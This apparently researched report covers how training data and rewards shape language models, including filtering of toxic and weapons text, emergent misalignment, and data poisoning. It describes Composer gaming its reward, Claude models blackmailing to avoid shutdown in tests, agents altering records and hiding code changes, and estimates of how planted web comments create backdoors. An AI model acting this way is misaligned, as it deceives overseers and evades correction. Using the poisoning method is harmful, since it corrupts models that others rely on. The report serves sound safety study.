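OpenAI later traced its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward that scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. It had used the reward to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word appeared 175% more often in its models' answers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

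The habit then spread to other personalities. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as fine-tuning examples or preference data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

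Cursor found two similar faults in the rewards it built from users' sessions with Composer. It had been discarding sessions in which the model made an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

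All these habits came from scoring rules, so searching the pre-training corpus would not have explained them.

### Records of work

AI developers increasingly want records of people doing their jobs. A forum post about a software bug may contain the solution, but a record of a coding session can also include the original files, the failed attempts, the error messages and whether the programmer kept the final change. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is far easier than simulating the programmer, which makes reactions from real users especially valuable.

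The largest known collection in use is Cursor's. Grok 4.5's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. That is substantial even compared with the about 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But xAI's August EU summary mentions Cursor only in connection with the later fine-tuning that produced Grok 4.6. Someone relying on the summary would look for the data's effects in the wrong stage of training, and might conclude that Cursor's data had no influence on Grok 4.5.

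Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much these records helped. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on CursorBench, a test of realistic coding tasks, compared with 66.7% for Grok 4.5 at the same setting. But xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also lists longer supplemental training, more AI-written data and a better training method. Cursor also accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench. Grok 4.6 may have inherited some of that advantage because xAI built it from Grok 4.5.

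The records may also reflect the habits of rival companies' models, since programmers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Cursor. The consultancy IDC (2026) warns that OpenAI's outputs in Cursor could be valuable training data for Grok, although it says nobody has accused Cursor of misusing them. If xAI trained on such outputs, Grok could have learned some of its habits from GPT or Claude.

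There is no public price for this data alone. According to Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor*, Elon Musk is acquiring Cursor for $60 billion, and its data should make Grok more competitive, but the price also covers Cursor's product, customers and staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic collect similar records through their coding tools. OpenAI may train on people's Codex tasks, and a separate setting controls whether it can use additional context from their coding environments. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change that setting. Anthropic trains on Claude Code sessions from consumer accounts with training enabled. It excludes the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies them into the conversation.

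### Work made to order

Developers mostly can't train on data from business accounts, so they pay people to produce similar work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired experienced professionals to create data representing real office and professional work. xAI's employees and "tutors" produce training data by holding text and audio conversations with its models.

Some commissioned material consists of tasks instead of answers. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified problems and how to check the solutions. Large groups of AI agents then built and tested the software environments in which the model would practise. Many of the problems had to be too hard for frontier models, because a model learns nothing new from tasks it can already do. Cursor estimates that some of the environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

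Such tasks can teach a model to investigate a problem, use tools and recover from mistakes. A professional can check work that an ordinary user would rate by how convincing it looks. But the person who writes the grading rule decides what counts as good work, and a flaw in that rule can teach the model bad habits, as Composer's rewards did. OpenAI and xAI do not disclose in their EU summaries how many tasks they commissioned, who wrote them or how much they paid.

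## Toxic and dangerous text: remove it or keep it

Raw web data includes racist abuse, research on dangerous viruses and sometimes illegal images, and developers have to decide what to remove before training. The best argument for removal is that post-training often hides an ability without erasing it. People can bring the ability back with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or by training the model a little further, but only if the model learned it in the first place. The best argument for keeping such text is that a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. Filters also delete a lot of harmless text by mistake.

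Whether developers should remove harmful material depends on what kind it is. Abusive language is a way of writing that a model can pick up from many sources. Knowledge useful for weapons consists of specific facts, which appear in relatively few documents. Developers must remove illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, even if doing so doesn't change the model's behaviour. The problem is real. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 Stanford report on finding and eliminating such images in the training data of generative models. Hash-matching finds only known images, so developers also need classifiers. Outsiders can rarely check the results, because possessing the images is usually a crime.

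### Training on 4chan

The main evidence for keeping some abusive text comes from an experiment with 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme posts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web pages plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points and kept the amount of clean text the same. They trained each version twice to limit the effect of chance.

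To find out how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers used 8,960 short texts that people had labelled toxic or harmless. They recorded how each model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, responded to the texts. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate toxic from harmless texts using those responses. On average, the probes were only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text. More importantly, that model had more heads with very accurate probes.

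Those heads are useful for steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads away from toxicity and compared the results with other treatments. The table shows how toxic the models' text was when they continued prompts from the ToxiGen test, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows their loss on ordinary web text, which rises if a treatment damages general ability.

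| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

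Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

The benefit varied with the treatment and the test. It was less than 2 points for supervised fine-tuning and about 11 points for preference training. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar results, with toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, respectively. Li and colleagues also tested the strongly steered models with jailbreaks for 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean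 one, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, and the main comparison did not include a model trained on the same amount of polite forum posts, so some of the benefit might come from informal writing of any kind. The results are less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the steering and use the more toxic version.

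### Why a familiar concept may be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. A model represents many concepts roughly as directions in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

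Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means its direction lies along the same line as another concept's.

Suppose the direction for abuse has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from abuse also moves it 8 units away from informal speech, which may make its chat stilted. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves only 2 units away from informal speech, so the developer can steer harder before doing much damage.

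They tested this idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. With N patterns and M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than:

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced its entanglement almost to the average. By analogy, a model trained on very little abusive text may represent abuse poorly and mix it up with other concepts.

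Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model. O'Brien and colleagues report that related public experiments on filtering toxic text used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Larger models have more dimensions, and their corpora contain far more abuse even when its share is small. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a 10% share would be 1.5 trillion tokens, probably far more than a model needs to learn what abuse looks like. The best share of toxic text for a small model is therefore a poor guide to the best share for a frontier model.

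An experiment on an even smaller corpus favours removal. BabyLM is a research competition in which teams train models on no more than 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), an analysis of the competition's corpus, classed 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the model's bias significantly and its performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the drop in bias. Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the new wording carried Llama's biases.

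*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the competition's organisers released a detoxified corpus for 2026 after research showed that models trained on the old one could produce hate speech. The BabyLM and 4chan results are compatible, because the BabyLM experiment measured bias during pre-training and the 4chan models were also more toxic before any treatment. The case for keeping abusive text depends on what the developer does after pre-training.

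### Filtering text about biological threats

Filtering has worked better at removing specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats in the training data. For safety, they tested the models on a proxy for dangerous knowledge, using questions about related biology that is not dangerous in itself. The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.

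Their filter has two steps. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from papers that experts had labelled as relevant. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small classifier then judges the whole text. In a test that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The list flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents, and the classifier ran only on those. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training.

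The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the list flags, which was 8.4% of documents in pre-training and 9.4% in midtraining. The weak version does the same in pre-training but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5%. These are the scores, in percent:

| Filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
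|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25% on the threat questions. When the researchers hid the options and calculated the probability the model gave each answer separately, the filtered models did little or no better than chance. When the options were shown, the weakly filtered model beat guessing by half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some of that lead may come from clues in the wording, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers had removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

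They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the training, describes this as resistance in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Its effect wore off quickly, even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology.

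The attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. Finding suitable text may be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The reason for the resistance is disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing how a model's weights are expressed, without changing its answers, can affect how quickly it relearns, so missing knowledge may not fully explain the resistance.

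Teaching the models false biology did not improve on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues added AI-written papers with deliberate errors to midtraining. Fine-tuning on such papers often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about biological threats. They suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic has tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding it, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. Claude was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier that did almost as well.

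Filtering reduced a model's score on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, the model lost a third of its lead over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model's scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had learned little about the subject, so the result is weak evidence about how well the filter would work on a frontier model.

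A filter's accuracy on sample documents can be misleading, so developers also need to train a model on the filtered data and test it. When Chen and colleagues added Claude as a second step after the small classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differed too much from the AI-written documents on which they had tested Claude.

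### Filtering individual tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text and can miss short harmful passages in documents about something else. Models can still learn from such passages, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping related subjects such as biology.

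A small classifier marks the medical tokens, using the words on both sides of each one. It can therefore treat "virus" differently in an article about flu and an article about computer security. Training then leaves the marked tokens out of the loss. In simplified form:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

Here mₜ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model still receives the marked tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a blank, so the model never receives them at all.

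Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure is probably rough, since it seems to require extending the trend to models smaller than any in the main experiment. Exam results support the general finding, though. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

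Filtering weakened the targeted skill more in larger models, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. This trend may not continue, because Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its input. Small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but that lowers performance on everything else.

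The models could still learn to refuse questions about knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data. After being taught to refuse medical questions, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

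This seems to conflict with the 4chan experiment, in which exposure to abuse made a model easier to control. Rathi and Radford suggest that the tasks are different. A model only has to detect unfamiliar vocabulary to refuse medical questions, but to avoid abuse it has to recognize when ordinary words are used cruelly, and filtering abusive posts removes the examples it would learn this from. Their filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions about one branch and refuse questions about another.

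O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. These explanations were fitted to a handful of experiments, and nobody has yet tested filtering for both knowledge and behaviour in the same large model.

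### Text supplied at answer time

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its input. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. An assistant with a search tool could fetch such a paper, so testing it with search turned off would overstate how much protection filtering provides.

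Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The danger also depends on how easy the text is to find. The person asking can find anything a search tool can, though a model might still help them understand it. Because models can use text supplied to them, developers of closed models could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users.

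### What crude filters throw away

Filters for abuse and sexual content often delete text by and about minorities. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The other two were HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from banned Reddit communities, and the toxicity classifier used for the Allen Institute's Dolma corpus.

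The list of sexual terms showed the clearest differences:

| People or region mentioned | Sentences flagged by the list of sexual terms |
|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Men | 47.3% |
| Central America | 99.3% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the list would delete 77% of everything written about transgender people. The rates also vary widely by filter. The Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences, while HateBERT flagged 0.4%. The list of slurs flagged 3.5% of the mentions of transgender people and 5.7% of the mentions of cisgender people.

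Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the 88.5% is not a general error rate. Two people also cannot represent the range of views about what is harmful, and these two disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

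The filters also let harmful text through. Three guardrails (models that check an assistant's inputs and outputs) each raised between 3,921 and 10,800 warnings on 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Many warnings concerned privacy, copyright or politics, which the filters were not designed to detect. But the students would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences, so many of the warnings were probably false alarms too.

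Filters also make mistakes with dialect. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which automated systems misread slurs that queer writers had reclaimed, and performed worst on text by the communities they were meant to protect. Other research found that word lists removed sex education and non-pornographic writing by queer people. Filtering this way could remove much of what a group's members write while keeping what outsiders write about them. Social-media posts are especially likely to be removed by mistake, because they contain more slang and swearing than most edited text.

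Outsiders can seldom tell whether a filter caused a closed model's ignorance or awkwardness about a group of people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new language model's corpus, but its account of the filtering does not give the amounts removed or the effect on different groups.

### Choosing for each target

Developers have good reason to remove weapons knowledge, and they must remove illegal material. The best amount of abusive language to keep depends on the post-training that follows, so a developer would have to test the two together.

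| Target | Evidence for removal | Evidence against removal | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | Less bias in small models; less toxicity before post-training | Small models that had seen 4chan posts responded better to steering and preference training; crude filters delete text by and about minorities | Toxicity before and after post-training; ability to recognise abuse; share of text removed for each group and dialect |
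| Knowledge useful for weapons | Lower scores on threat questions, little loss elsewhere and some resistance to fine-tuning | Models can still use text supplied at answer time; filters may remove useful science | Threat questions with and without source texts; scores in neighbouring subjects; fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge |
| Illegal material | The law and the harm to victims require it, whatever the effect on the model | None | Known illegal files that remain; how often classifiers miss new material, as checked by bodies with legal authority to handle it |

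## Small amounts of data with large effects

Even a thorough filter leaves some unwanted text in a corpus, and several experiments have found that a few thousand bad documents among billions can have large effects. A source's share of the mix is therefore a poor guide to its influence, which can depend more on when in training the text is used and how much other text covers the same situation.

### From insecure code to hostile answers

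In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, some of its answers contained praise for Nazis, lies or dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want and that did not appear in the training examples. According to The Decoder, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

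If each example had 500 tokens, the dataset would total 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. In one, the requests stayed the same but the code was secure, and the model did not become misaligned. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching, and the model again behaved normally in the tests. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the hostility. Variety also mattered, since models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

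Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors, which are harder for a reviewer to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

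All these datasets were artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people had written, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Which character the model plays

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into separate features, and found one they call the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning made the model draw on them more because they made the bad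 answers more probable.

A simplified calculation shows how many weak hints could add up to a change of character:

odds(malicious, after N examples) = odds(malicious, before) × kᴺ

Here k is how many times more likely a malicious character is than a helpful one to give each answer. Suppose the odds of a malicious character to a helpful one start at 1 to 10,000 and k is only 1.002. After 500 distinct examples the odds are about 1 to 3,700, but after 6,000 they are about 16 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code, a helpful character is just as likely to supply it, so k is 1 and the odds do not change. The numbers are invented, and training does not literally calculate these odds, but the pattern matches the results for dataset size and for the teaching requests.

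Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data inside the original model:

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

In this formula, h is the model's internal activity on the test question, μ is its average activity on the training questions, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict where misalignment would appear.

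Li, Dai and colleagues found no such pattern, on average, in models that they simply told to act evil, and take this as evidence against the persona explanation. But the correlations for these four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the correlation for Olmo 3.1 was almost the same whether it was told to act evil or fine-tuned. The two explanations may also be compatible, if fine-tuning teaches the model to play a malicious character mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

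The size of the effect varies between models and tests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found that deception rose by 23.1 points and general misalignment by 13.4, but it cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and can hide which behaviours changed.

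### Cures that hide the problem

Early results suggested that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 small updates, using fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery but attributes it largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

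Dubiński and colleagues found that the usual fixes can leave the misalignment in place but make it appear only in certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

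The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful chats after the insecure code worked better. It cut the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

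Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The misalignment then came back under harmless prompts, such as one calling the model "maximally truth-seeking". It was especially frequent when the prompt told the model not to worry about offending politically correct people. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

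They also found a problem with the original teaching control. When they worded the test questions like the teaching requests, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. A developer who finds bad examples in a fine-tuning set therefore needs to test the model on both ordinary questions and questions that resemble those examples.

### Text about AI

Training data also includes a great deal of text about AI, including safety research, news and science fiction about machines that turn on people. If a model learns from this text how an AI is likely to act, it may act that way when told that it is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

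One model had ordinary data. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, which flagged 9.3% of pre-training documents. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% of AI-written documents, such as articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The test questions described a dilemma and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

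| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the good examples is much clearer than the harm of the bad ones. The bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51%, but guessing between two actions would give 50%, so the model's choices may only have become more random. The bad examples also made no difference on the questions without matching documents. The good examples lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that the model did more than memorise answers to particular dilemmas.

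All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in the 4chan experiment, early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct.

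Adding 500 million tokens of good examples near the end of training gave most of the benefit of adding ten times as many tokens throughout. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 15.2% when the examples came at the very end and 13.2% when they were spread throughout. Bad examples also had a lasting effect when added late, but not when spread throughout.

Choosing between two written actions is much simpler than acting as an agent. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mix. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning on graded tasks, and its safety examples mostly covered misuse by people rather than the dilemmas in the test. The added documents also lowered average scores on general ability by 2 to 4 points and did not protect the models from emergent misalignment in the team's tests.

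### Stories and reasons

Anthropic has reported similar effects in its own models. In its tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of chats without tools. They argue that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pre-training, probably including those in science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

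Researchers trained base models on stories about AI systems acting well and on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the large version of this dataset reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

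The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of tests that included blackmail and sabotage. Fine-tuning it on about 30 million tokens showing an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advised users on their own dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. This result depended on Claude first rewriting the answers to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

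Kutasov and colleagues tested their own company's models on a limited set of scenarios and do not know which features of the stories helped. Training on near-copies of the test can also make a model seem safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures by agents in simulated workplaces, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

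### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Outsiders can deliberately add text to a corpus, which researchers call data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data.

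With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to change how the model responds to it.

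The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach and to measure. It does not show that 250 documents could change a model's opinions or make it help criminals. The largest training corpus had 260 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1's. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour.

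Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive post-training, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their work as showing that they do. Other evidence is mixed. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others found that some pre-training backdoors survived, but they had poisoned 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues used. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that preference training on clean data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, whereas Hubinger and others (2024) found that backdoors planted this way could survive safety training.

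### Comment sections as a way in

To reach a model, planted text first has to survive the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to comments on public web pages. They simulated the process on copies of pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on real sites, and used the filters from Dolma 3. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps them) × P(filters keep the page)

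= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result, 0.13%, is a share of all the pages, most of which have no comment section. About 4% of the comments placed on pages would survive. Even 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber the Wikipedia pages in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 comments into a corpus would take attempts on 100,000 to 1 million pages, which automated accounts could manage.

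Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much text as 250 of the documents, so they might not be enough to create the same backdoor.

Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001% of training tokens raised the preference for the favoured side from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much planted text raised the preference only to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, these increases shrank to 2.3 and 2.6 percentage points. The larger models generally lost more of the effect than the smaller ones, but all of them were much smaller than frontier models.

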